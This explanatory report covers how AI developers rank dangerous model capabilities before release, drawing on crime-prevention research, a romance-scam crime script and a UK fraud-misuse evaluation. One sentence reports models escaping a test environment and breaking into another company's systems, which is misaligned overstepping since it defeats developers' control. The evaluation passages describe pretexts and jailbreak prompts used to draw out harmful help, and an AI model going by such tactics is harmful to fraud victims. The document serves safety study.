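# Frameworks for prioritising dangerous AI model capabilities before release

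## What is ranked before a model is released, and why

Before an AI company releases a new general-purpose model, its staff and outside testers try to find out whether the model could help someone commit a serious crime or build a weapon. They cannot test every possibility, so developers and governments use prioritisation frameworks to decide which dangerous abilities to examine first and which to guard against. Some are company policy, some are law, and some come from research on crime and risk.

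### General-purpose models and their misuse

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first pre-train a model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They then refine it with further training. Because developers don't program each skill separately, they can't simply leave out the harmful ones. They can filter some dangerous material from the training data, which helps where the knowledge is specialised, as with biological threats, but helps much less with a skill like writing a convincing email. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, observed that current methods tend to produce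 useful and harmful capabilities together, including some that the developers never intended. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help engineers repair them or intruders exploit them.

Misuse means the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. It excludes accidents and cases where a model acts against its user's wishes. A misuse-enabling capability is something the model can do that removes or lowers an obstacle for a person trying to cause harm, so the obstacle matters as much as the model's skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes this with a ladder and a gate. The rungs are expertise, money, materials and access, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A model may add rungs, but a state laboratory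 and a lone novice start at different heights, so the same model can matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance, speed or scale of success compared with the tools already available. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A 153-person laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage procedure, so uplift in writing a protocol is evidently different from uplift in doing the laboratory work.

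Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. It depends on uplift, but also on how many people would attempt the harm, what other obstacles they face, and whether they could get the same help from another model. A new model might greatly outperform a search engine and still add little risk if people can already download an equally capable model.

Analysts connect a skill to a harm by writing a threat model, which describes how a particular kind of actor could cause a particular harm, including the steps and resources needed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary federal guidelines, advises developers to write threat models before training begins and to note which steps the model could help with. Many steps need equipment or physical access that a model cannot supply.

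### Evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has a skill that would matter on one of these paths. The cheapest evaluations are question sets that a computer can mark. In more realistic ones, the model tries to break into a practice computer network, or an expert plays an attacker and grades the model's answers. An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who don't.

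Developers compare a model's test results with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which they must add safeguards or hold the model back. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring accounts or restricting access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual reasoning, in which the developer maps each threshold to a measurable score and a model that scores lower needs no special safeguards because misuse is implausible.

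A model may fail a test only because the testers did not try hard enough, which weakens that reasoning. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type. Other researchers then built better supporting software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Evaluations therefore set a lower bound on what a model can do. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a negative result could in principle be enough, if the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out the model's abilities. They think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats.

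The consequences of a mistake depend on how the model is released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or close an account later. The decision to release an open-weight model is close to final, because anyone can download its trained parameters and the developer cannot then withdraw it or control its use.

### From GPT-2 to binding rules

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but held back the largest version over worries about fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. General policies, covering more than a single model, came in 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*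 and found that all three companies set conditions for halting development and deployment if protections fell short. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Binding rules also began to apply that year, notably the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models in August.

Most of these procedures are tied to a model's release, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing at that point does not adequately manage the risks. Crash tests suit cars because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful model can do damage while still inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Release still matters greatly for misuse by outsiders because,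 theft aside, that is when most of them first get access to the model.

### Why developers have to choose

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, persuasion and weapons acquisition, and said that the list was incomplete. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. Nine capabilities and four kinds of actor make 36 comparisons, and specifying particular harms or targets adds more.

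Some of those comparisons need experts in chemical and biological weapons, but knowledge of these weapons is closely guarded, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that developers may have no access to the experts they need. Bengio and colleagues note that a realistic study of weapons development might also breach national security law or an arms treaty, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some testers now get days with a model before release where they once had weeks, and that larger security tests use so much computing power that their cost is becoming prohibitive.

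One response is to test everything with inexpensive tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends something close to this, with inexpensive automated tests first and precise ones only where the result is worrying or unclear. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide where the extra effort goes. Inexpensive tests can raise alarms that a realistic test would not confirm, and the GPT-4 Turbo case shows that they can also miss a skill that more effort would reveal.

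A developer also can't skip the testing and block everything that looks risky, because measures that limit harmful use tend to limit beneficial use as well. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and say it usually gets worse the closer a measure comes to the model's core abilities. A rule against any text about violence, for example, would stop some threats but also block legitimate work by novelists and students of literature. Where possible, they prefer to act later, for instance by taking down harmful images or prosecuting offenders. Restrictions on the model itself make most sense to them when the harm is severe, when later measures work badly, or when the restriction can be narrow. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), the paper behind their essay, leaves the question of which misuses are severe enough to future research.

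### Fraud messages and biological weapons

If a model could write fraud messages tailored to individual victims and also give some help with a biological weapon, its developer would have to decide which risk to deal with first.

Fraud is far more common than biological attacks. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The largest group, 191,561, concerned phishing or spoofing, in which the sender poses as someone the victim trusts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses from AI-enabled fraud, or roughly $40,000 per complaint. These figures are probably too low, since embarrassed victims often don't report fraud. Biological attacks are rare,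 and Shevlane and colleagues point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail when they attempt very large-scale harm.

Ranking by severity reverses the order, putting biological attacks above cyber-enabled fraud. Shevlane and colleagues call harms "extreme" only if they are on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A successful biological attack could kill that many people. Losses from all cyber-enabled fraud reported to the FBI in 2025, with or without AI, came to $17.7 billion, well below the damage threshold.

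Fraud again ranks higher on profit, if profit means money. The FBI centre's IC3 brochure attributes $3 billion of losses in 2025 to business email compromise, in which criminals use a company's email to divert payments. Phishing, the most common complaint, is not among the ten costliest types, perhaps because it is often the first step in a crime that the FBI counts under another name. A biological weapon earns almost no money. But criminal profit in the wider sense covers whatever offenders want, including terror and status, and a very small number of people would get what they want from a mass killing.

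Ease of policing is the hardest factor to interpret. A biological weapon requires physical materials, so authorities can intervene in the supply. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and sequences. This screening has gaps, and CSIS noted in summer 2026 that the US government's revised screening framework, due a year earlier, was still unfinished. Fraud needs no controlled material, and a request for a scam message can look much like a request for ordinary business correspondence. Fraud is therefore harder to intercept at the source, but failing to intercept a pathogen could be far worse.

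Some scoring schemes rate harm, criminal profit, achievability (how feasible the misuse is) and defeatability (how hard it is to stop) separately before combining them, because these are different things and more data would not make their ratings agree.

### Four rankings that are easy to confuse

When a company says that it "prioritises" biological weapons, the statement could refer to any of four lists.

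| Object of the ranking | Question | What moves an item up |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Which outcomes matter most? | Deaths, losses, number of victims, likelihood |
| Capabilities | Which of the model's skills bring people closest to those outcomes? | Large uplift for actors who lack little else |
| Evaluations | Which tests should the team run in the time it has? | An uncertain answer that could change the decision, at a bearable cost |
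| Safeguards | Which protections should the team build first? | Much harm prevented for little legitimate use lost, and no better barrier elsewhere |

A harm and the capability that contributes to it can rank differently. Nuclear weapons belong near the top of any list of harms, but the ability to help an ordinary user build one ranks low because a model cannot supply enriched uranium or a factory. The same capability ranks higher when the user is a state that already has reactors and trained staff. Harms and capabilities also do not correspond one to one. Persuasive writing can serve fraud, blackmail and propaganda, and Shevlane and colleagues expect the most dangerous scenarios to combine several capabilities.

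Whether a capability is worth testing depends on how uncertain developers are that a model has it, as well as on how dangerous it is. Fluent, human-sounding text is useful to a fraudster, but an elaborate evaluation of it would tell a developer little. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who had talked with GPT-4o for five minutes took its text for a human's 77% of the time. Testers are scarce, and their time is better spent on whether a model can help with biological weapons, which is still in doubt. Developers also have to choose which models to test, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, includes methods for deciding which training runs warrant more extensive evaluation.

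Safeguards can be worth building before test results are conclusive. In 2025, several developers released models with extra protections against weapons-related requests because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. For fraud, the best protection may be partly outside the model, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers work with other companies on filtering. A developer may have good reasons for not running a fraud evaluation, so the omission does not show that it considers fraud harmless.

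## What crime prevention research says about opportunity and effort

A capability enables misuse when it removes an obstacle, and criminologists have studied the effects of putting obstacles in offenders' way since the 1970s. Their approach, situational crime prevention, reduces crime by changing the opportunities for it rather than the people who commit it. A steering lock, for example, makes a car harder to steal without changing anyone's wish to steal it. Ronald Clarke, who did most to develop the approach, described it in 1983 as changing the immediate environment "so as to reduce the opportunities for crime and increase its risks", a definition that Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* reproduces. He meant the risks as offenders perceive them, so a measure can work partly by reputation. The College of Policing's guidance for British police, *What is situational crime prevention?*, still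 directed officers to the standard list of techniques in July 2026.

### Offenders who weigh effort, risk and reward

Clarke and Derek Cornish supplied most of the theory, which they call the rational choice perspective, in *Modeling Offenders' Decisions* (1985) and *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986). They restated it in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003). Offenders have ordinary wants, such as money, status or excitement, and try to satisfy them with as little risk and effort as they can. They make two kinds of decision. In an involvement decision, a person compares legal and criminal ways of getting something, settles on a type of crime and becomes ready to commit it. In an event decision, the person chooses where, when, how and against whom to commit a particular crime.

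Situational prevention works almost entirely on event decisions. Somebody may drift into fraud over several months for reasons that no software company can influence. But the choice to send a particular message to a particular pensioner is an event decision, which a refusal by the model or a delay at the bank can affect. Designers of these measures don't need to know who the offender is, which suits AI developers, who often know little about their users. Cornish and Clarke admit that this account simplifies real decision-making, but they wanted a theory "good enough" for practical work.

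Routine activity theory explains how crime can rise without any increase in the number of people who want to commit it. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, who proposed the theory in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), argued that a predatory crime needs a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet in the absence of anyone able to prevent it. American burglary rose after the 1960s partly because more homes stood empty during the day and valuable goods had become lighter. By the same reasoning, a new AI model could increase fraud by letting existing fraudsters reach more victims, or victims who speak another language.

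The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a similar approach in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* It looks for the stages of a crime at which AI could most improve an offender's chances. Criminologists call a stage-by-stage account of a crime a crime script.

### Twenty-five techniques under five aims

Clarke's 1997 list had 16 techniques. Cornish and Clarke expanded it to 25 in 2003, with five techniques under each of five aims. The established examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, and the AI examples apply the same aims to misuse.

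| Aim | Established examples | Possible counterparts for AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Steering locks; limits on selling spray paint to juveniles | Training a model to refuse; giving only vetted users its strongest hacking abilities |
| Raise the risk | Taxi driver IDs; red-light cameras | Checking who holds an account; monitoring accounts for signs of fraud |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags on merchandise; monitoring of pawn shops | Delaying bank payments to new recipients; taking down faked images quickly |
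| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival soccer fans; censoring details of how a crime was done | Training a model not to feed a user's anger; leaving working methods out of public reports on misuse |
| Remove excuses | Signs that read "Shoplifting is stealing"; easy library checkout | Warning a user that submitting a faked receipt is fraud |

Some measures serve several aims. An identity check, for example, takes effort to get round and makes an offender easier to trace. Ekblom and Hirschfield therefore sort measures by how they influence the offender, in an alternative scheme of 11 principles. The scheme is for security managers who have to spot people scouting public places for an attack.

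The techniques for raising risk work by increasing the chance of capture rather than the severity of punishment. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40*, offenders say in interviews that they worry more about getting caught than about the punishment. This is reasonable, since they can lower their chance of capture by being careful but can do little about the sentence. For AI models, this favours account monitoring over threats of prosecution, but people can run open-weight models without an account. The UK AI Security Institute notes that companies are now compressing models to run on smartphones. The developer of a model that runs without an account has to rely mainly on increasing the effort that misuse takes, and has to do so before release.

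The 2003 list covers locks and lighting in more depth than knowledge, though it includes controls on tools and the censoring of criminal methods. The Police Foundation's *Modes of prevention* (2010) goes further and proposes limiting access to "targets, tools, information and skills", the last two of which a language model supplies.

Raising the effort a crime requires also deters less if a machine does the work. Having to try fifty wordings to get past a safeguard is a serious nuisance for a fraudster who types each one, but hardly a nuisance for one whose AI agent can try them all overnight. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) asks the broader question of whether theories of crime developed for humans can explain how autonomous AI agents behave towards one another. In misuse, a human still chooses the crime, so the rational choice perspective still applies, but persisting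 may take almost no effort.

### Suicide and the British gas supply

Some of the best-known evidence that opportunity matters concerns suicide, not crime. In the 1960s and early 1970s, British gas suppliers gradually removed carbon monoxide from domestic gas. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides continued to rise in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

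These figures imply that deaths by all other methods together rose by fewer than 300 a year. Even if all the extra deaths resulted from people switching from gas, they would replace only about one in eight of the gas suicides of 1963. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that removing an opportunity can prevent even deeply motivated acts without displacement to another method, place, time or target.

Nobody ran an experiment, so something else might have caused the fall in suicides. Kreitman (1976) found in *The coal gas story* that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group between 1960 and 1971 as the carbon monoxide content of gas fell. That timing is hard to explain in any other way. But Kreitman also found that suicides by other methods generally rose, and markedly in some groups. In Scotland and the Netherlands, total suicides seemed to fall less than in England and Wales. Clarke and Mayhew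 replied in a later note, *Crime as Opportunity*, that an unrelated rise in other suicides had hidden the benefit.

That reply could excuse almost any disappointing result, so it needs independent support. Kreitman and Platt provide some in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*. They found that suicide by other means rose and fell with unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88, although they thought the link was complex and probably largely indirect. Some people may well have switched methods, but the totals for England and Wales don't fit switching on a scale that cancelled the benefit.

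The gas case is encouraging for efforts to remove dangerous capabilities, but the intervention was unusually complete because the new gas reached every home and nobody could order the old kind from another supplier. Training one company's AI model to refuse a request changes much less if a rival's model will answer it. A closer parallel would be a safeguard that every major developer adopts before any open-weight model has the dangerous capability.

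### Whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

The main evidence on crime displacement comes from Guerette and Bowers (2009), *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational measures, 102 of which allowed them to check for side effects. These yielded 574 observations, since a single project might look for displacement of several kinds or in several places. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was consistent with displacement or with diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond the measure's direct reach. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

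*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of interventions in larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

The overall percentages are less reassuring for AI than they look. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the observations by type, and nearly half concern crime moving to another place.

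| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Someone refused by a model is more likely to switch to another tool or another crime than to another location. When the observations about place are excluded, displacement appears in 84 of the remaining 300 and diffusion in 52. Displacement is still the exception, but diffusion is no longer about as common. Only 49 observations concern a change of method, and they record whether a shift occurred, not how large it was. The Center adds that evaluators cannot see some displacement, for instance when offenders move to internet fraud, which is harder to detect.

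Offenders often stick to the places and techniques they know because switching is hard work. They usually learned these from experience or from other offenders, and the opportunistic majority won't take the trouble to learn new ones. The Center's examples include cheque fraud in Sweden, which fell greatly after new identification procedures were introduced, with no sign that the fraudsters had moved to other crimes.

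All 102 evaluations predate general-purpose AI models, which can teach an offender a new technique or carry it out for them. If a developer blocks one kind of scam but the model still helps with a similar one, the offender can switch without spending weeks learning. The 2009 figures are therefore more likely to understate than overstate displacement between AI-assisted crimes. This is an inference from the reasons offenders don't switch, not a measured effect. It suggests that developers should group closely related misuses and guard against them together.

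### Checklists for stolen goods, targets and weapons

Crime is concentrated, and criminologists have written checklists to predict where. Under one of these, CRAVED, thieves prefer goods that are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (easy to sell). Theft rates can differ widely between products. According to Center for Problem-Oriented Policing figures for American cars from 2001 to 2003, Cadillac Escalade owners made theft claims at about four times the average rate and twenty times the rate of Buick LeSabre owners. Both are large, comfortable cars, so value alone doesn't explain the gap.

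Clarke and Newman (2006), in *Outsmarting the terrorists*, extended this approach to terrorism. Their checklist for targets is EVIL DONE: exposed, vital, iconic, legitimate (in the eyes of the attackers' supporters), destructible, occupied, near and easy. *All terrorism is local*, a set of training slides, uses it to score sites in Los Angeles. The port scores 27 in total, with 5 each for exposed and vital but 1 for iconic. City Hall scores 24, Disneyland and the international airport 22 each, the Beverly Hills Hotel 18 and the zoo 17.

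A police chief with a fixed budget has to choose which targets to protect first, and scoring them at least lets others challenge the reasons for the choice. But adding the scores together lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another, even when the low score should rule the target out. Disneyland and the airport also get the same total, presumably for different reasons that would call for different protection.

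The checklist for weapons is MURDEROUS: multipurpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. Destructiveness is only one of these nine qualities. According to the slides, terrorists mostly choose guns and explosives, and *Policing Terrorism*, a guide for police executives by Newman and Clarke (2008), has a chapter called "Don't Unduly Fear Weapons of Mass Destruction".

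AI capabilities fit this list badly. Every capability of a general-purpose model is multipurpose, so that criterion doesn't distinguish between them. A capability is destructive only when somebody combines it with materials or a vulnerable target. Whether its use is detectable depends more on how the developer releases the model than on the capability itself. The criteria "reliable" and "uncomplicated" still apply. Instructions that are wrong one time in five are dangerous to rely on, particularly for a novice who can't tell when they are wrong, and a tool that only an expert can use gives little help to anyone else.

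Clarke and Newman's list of weapon properties fits AI models least well on copying. Explosives run out and police can seize them, but a downloaded model is never used up and an extra copy costs almost nothing. "Removable" and "obtainable" are therefore at their maximum from the day of an open-weight release onward. The list also omits uplift and the number of people who could use the tool at once. Clarke and Newman treat tools, such as phones and vehicles, separately from weapons, and most AI capabilities belong with the tools.

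MURDEROUS is more useful if developers score the weapon twice, once with the model's help and once without. Terrorists seldom choose biological weapons, partly because they are complicated, unreliable and dangerous to their makers. A model that gave good laboratory advice might improve all three scores without making the materials easier to obtain. Developers can compare the two sets of scores to see which obstacles the model removes and which remain. A single score for "biological capability" would hide this difference.

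### Provocation, emotion and determination

Richard Wortley, a psychologist who studied prisons, objected that situations can create the wish to offend as well as offer opportunities to people who already have it. He called the causes of this wish precipitators. In Cornish and Clarke's summary, they include cues that put a crime in someone's mind, pressure from others, settings that make an offence seem excusable, and provocations such as crowding or noise. Wortley also warned that heavy-handed controls can provoke people.

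Cornish and Clarke accepted much of this and included "reduce provocations" in their 2003 list as a result, but they disputed how often provocations matter. Their standard offender is a predator who arrives ready to commit the crime and ignores appeals to conscience. They contrast the predator with two other types. The "mundane" offender is mostly law-abiding but fiddles expenses or drives home drunk, and needs an excuse to do so. The "provoked" offender would not have acted without the provocation. Provocations matter most, they argued, when they are repeated, inescapable or life-threatening, or when they touch something central to a person's life. Prisons meet several of these conditions, unlike shopping streets.

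They conceded that nobody yet knew how many offenders are provoked by situations, so they ranked predators first based on a judgement about which crimes cause the most trouble. That judgement is probably right for organised fraud, since a warning about faked receipts might stop an employee padding an expenses claim but won't stop a gang. Their reply is weaker for a chatbot that an angry or isolated person talks to every day, because repetition is one of their own conditions. Scoring only the technical help a model gives would miss any encouragement it gave to commit the crime.

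In 2007, the cultural criminologist Keith Hayward criticised the rational choice perspective, arguing that it suits theft much better than expressive crime. People commit expressive crimes out of anger or for excitement, and the act may be its own reward. Defenders can answer that emotional offenders also respond to opportunity. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes expressive offenders as less likely than others to displace once their situation changes, and the gas case concerned an act of despair.

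This answer is good for prevention but doesn't help much with prediction. Analysts can estimate what a fraudster earns from a scam, but they have no comparable figure for the satisfaction someone gets from humiliating a former partner with faked images, so a ranking based on financial gain will put such abuse too low.

Terrorists are the hardest case for these methods. Raising the risk of arrest does much less to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. The Center also reports that highly motivated offenders are the most likely to learn new skills and carry on. Clarke and Newman argue, however, that even the most committed terrorist needs a target, weapons, tools and favourable conditions, and that governments can act on each. Their book uses airliner hijackings to show how opportunity can be reduced, and analyses suicide bombings step by step.

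There is a persuasive case that effort matters to terrorists, but closing one route may not be enough, and some researchers model attackers as switching between methods. Cornish and Clarke wrote that the goal with professional criminals was to reduce offending, not to prevent it altogether. Halving burglary would be a major success by that standard, but terrorism needs a stricter one, because stopping half of all attempted mass killings still leaves the other half. There are also too few such attempts to evaluate a safeguard by counting them, as Guerette and Bowers could with ordinary crime. Their displacement figures are therefore a reasonable guide to casual and opportunistic misuse, but a poor basis for assuming that a terrorist will give up when one model refuses to help.

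## Drawing up the list of capabilities to consider

Testers can check a model only for narrow capabilities, such as writing convincing messages in a particular language or finding the flaw in a particular program, and not for "fraud" or "bioterrorism", because those outcomes also depend on people, money and luck. To get from a feared harm to capabilities that can be tested, an analyst names an offender and a harm, writes out the steps of the crime, marks the steps that now stop people, and asks which of them a model could make easier. The capabilities a model would need to do so form the list to consider.

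### From an offender to a testable capability

The analyst starts by describing who might misuse the model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) writes that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or change them from one test to the next. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would write the description down before testing, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. Otherwise they could see the results and then choose an attacker whom the model hardly helps.

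In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Cornish based the crime script on an idea cognitive scientists had used to explain how people know what to do in a restaurant (enter, order, eat, pay, leave). Crimes also follow an order, and his general template runs from preparation and entry to the setting, through the main act, to the aftermath and exit. He advised investigators to start from the template rather than from offenders' own stories, because they would then notice which scenes were missing. Professional habits also leave gaps. Police know a lot about how thieves disguise stolen cars, which helps with detection, but have collected less information that would help prevent the thefts.

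Cornish also listed the points at which a crime tends to fail, using the theft of fast cars for joyriding as an example, and matched preventive measures to stages of the crime. An AI developer can use such a list to identify capabilities to consider, since a model's help would matter most at the points where offenders now fail.

The method is not fully settled. Dehghanniri and Borrion found no publication that described the whole process of writing a crime script, and Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, called its conceptual foundation "rather unclear". Two competent analysts could divide the same crime into different steps and list different capabilities. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, still list frameworks connecting AI capabilities to later harm as future work.

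### A romance scam, step by step

In a romance-baiting scam, the offender builds a romantic or friendly relationship by text message and persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from these operations, most of them trafficked workers. The stages in this table follow their account, but the last column is a judgement.

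| Stage | What the offender must do | Main obstacle | Could a text model remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Obtain false profiles and a fake investment site | Money, though both are cheap to buy | Hardly; the obstacle is already low |
| First contact | Message many strangers and keep the promising ones | Staff time and languages | Largely |
| Building trust | Keep up a believable relationship for weeks | Staff time, languages and consistency | Largely |
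| Taking the money | Get the victim to invest, then invest more | Skill in handling doubts | Partly |
| Laundering | Move the proceeds out of reach | Accounts and accomplices | Very little |

Most of the labour goes into the stages in the second and third rows. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and building trust, mostly from prepared scripts. Senior staff took over to extract the money, a stage insiders thought too important to leave to a machine.

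Based on this script, the developer can test whether the model can keep up a consistent, affectionate persona for weeks, in several languages and many conversations at once. Building a fake trading site doesn't belong on the list because, according to one worker, a copy could be bought for a little over $200. Lists of dangerous capabilities often include "persuasion", but that entry would cover both the weeks of friendly messages and the final demand for money, and a model might be good at one and poor at the other.

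A capability's priority depends on the offender. Someone working alone can manage only a few relationships, so a model that ran hundreds would greatly extend what that person could do. A syndicate already has the workers, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. A fall in the price of AI might therefore change the syndicate's behaviour more than an improvement in the model's writing.

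Syndicates already use models for parts of the work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. The interviewers recruited through charities and survivor networks, so the sample isn't random, but a unanimous answer is hard to dismiss. The work also looks innocent, and three commercial and open moderation filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues gave them. In a small trial, volunteers trusted a model more than a human partner. An analyst who listed only requests that sound criminal would miss the most useful help a model gives these syndicates.

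### The AI Security Institute's fraud study

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) turns a crime script directly into test questions. The researchers used British fraud law and records of past incidents to divide the crime into six stages: planning, gathering intelligence, falsifying identities or documents, engaging the victim, evading detection, and scaling up. Police and policy experts checked the stages. The researchers then chose three crimes (romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft) and three types of offender (a non-technical individual, a technical individual, and an organised group).

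The researchers wrote twelve prompts for each of the nine combinations, two for each stage, using the second to ask for more detail. They gave the model all twelve in order within one conversation, which is closer to real use than a single question. In development, the paired prompts produced fewer refusals and fuller answers. The researchers fixed the prompts in advance, which makes models easy to compare, but a real offender would adapt to the replies.

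Every sequence had two versions, one with an openly criminal purpose and one with an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security, for a total of 216 prompts. Some runs also included simple "jailbreak" instructions intended to switch off the model's safeguards.

Mai and colleagues tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI. Two were "uncensored" open-weight models, which other people had retrained not to refuse requests. The researchers ran each of 20,088 configurations of model and prompt five times. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers after they had compared its grades with human experts' grades.

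The grader used two six-point scales, one for actionability and one for information access. On actionability, a refusal scored 1, generic information 2, a draft that needed work 3 and ready-to-use material 4. Scores of 5 and 6 were reserved for tools that could carry out tasks. On information access, a 2 meant roughly what a basic web search would find, and a 4 meant detailed guidance that included troubleshooting.

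| Share of responses | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| All models, scoring 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| All models, scoring 4 or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Uncensored models, scoring 4 or more | 22.5% | 10.7% |

An innocent pretext raised the predicted score by an average of 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The gap was largest for identity theft, where models refused nearly all openly criminal requests but helped noticeably more under a pretext. The type of offender made little difference, and the simple jailbreaks made almost none.

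The AI Security Institute's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, concludes that safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. Both uncensored models were fairly small, so nobody tested a leading model with its safeguards removed. The scores also mix ability with willingness, because a refusal scores 1 whether or not the model could have helped. Anyone drawing up a list of capabilities needs to separate the two, since an outsider can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards but can't so easily give it a new skill.

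The study tested only text, not cloned voices or the faked images and video involved in much reported AI fraud. The researchers also didn't measure how the models compared with people using a search engine, and relied on experts to judge what such a search would find. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best available.

The low scores can be accurate even though every recent insider in the interviews used ChatGPT daily, because the two groups of researchers looked at different kinds of help.

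Mai and colleagues measured information and materials, which a syndicate with its own training and playbooks already has. One syndicate's AI specialist said instead that models saved time and made the scripts more convincing. An analyst who asks only what an offender needs to know at each step will overlook the steps that take a long time.

### Google DeepMind's search for costly steps

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used the cyberattack chain, the defence company Lockheed Martin's seven-stage counterpart of the crime script. Their main worry was that AI could greatly reduce the time and money needed for stages that had previously taken months of expert work.

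They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, including activity by known hacking groups on Google's Gemini, and added detailed accounts of breaches from the security firm Mandiant. From these they chose seven typical attacks, favouring ones that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic
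- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which targets the databases behind websites
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders don't yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

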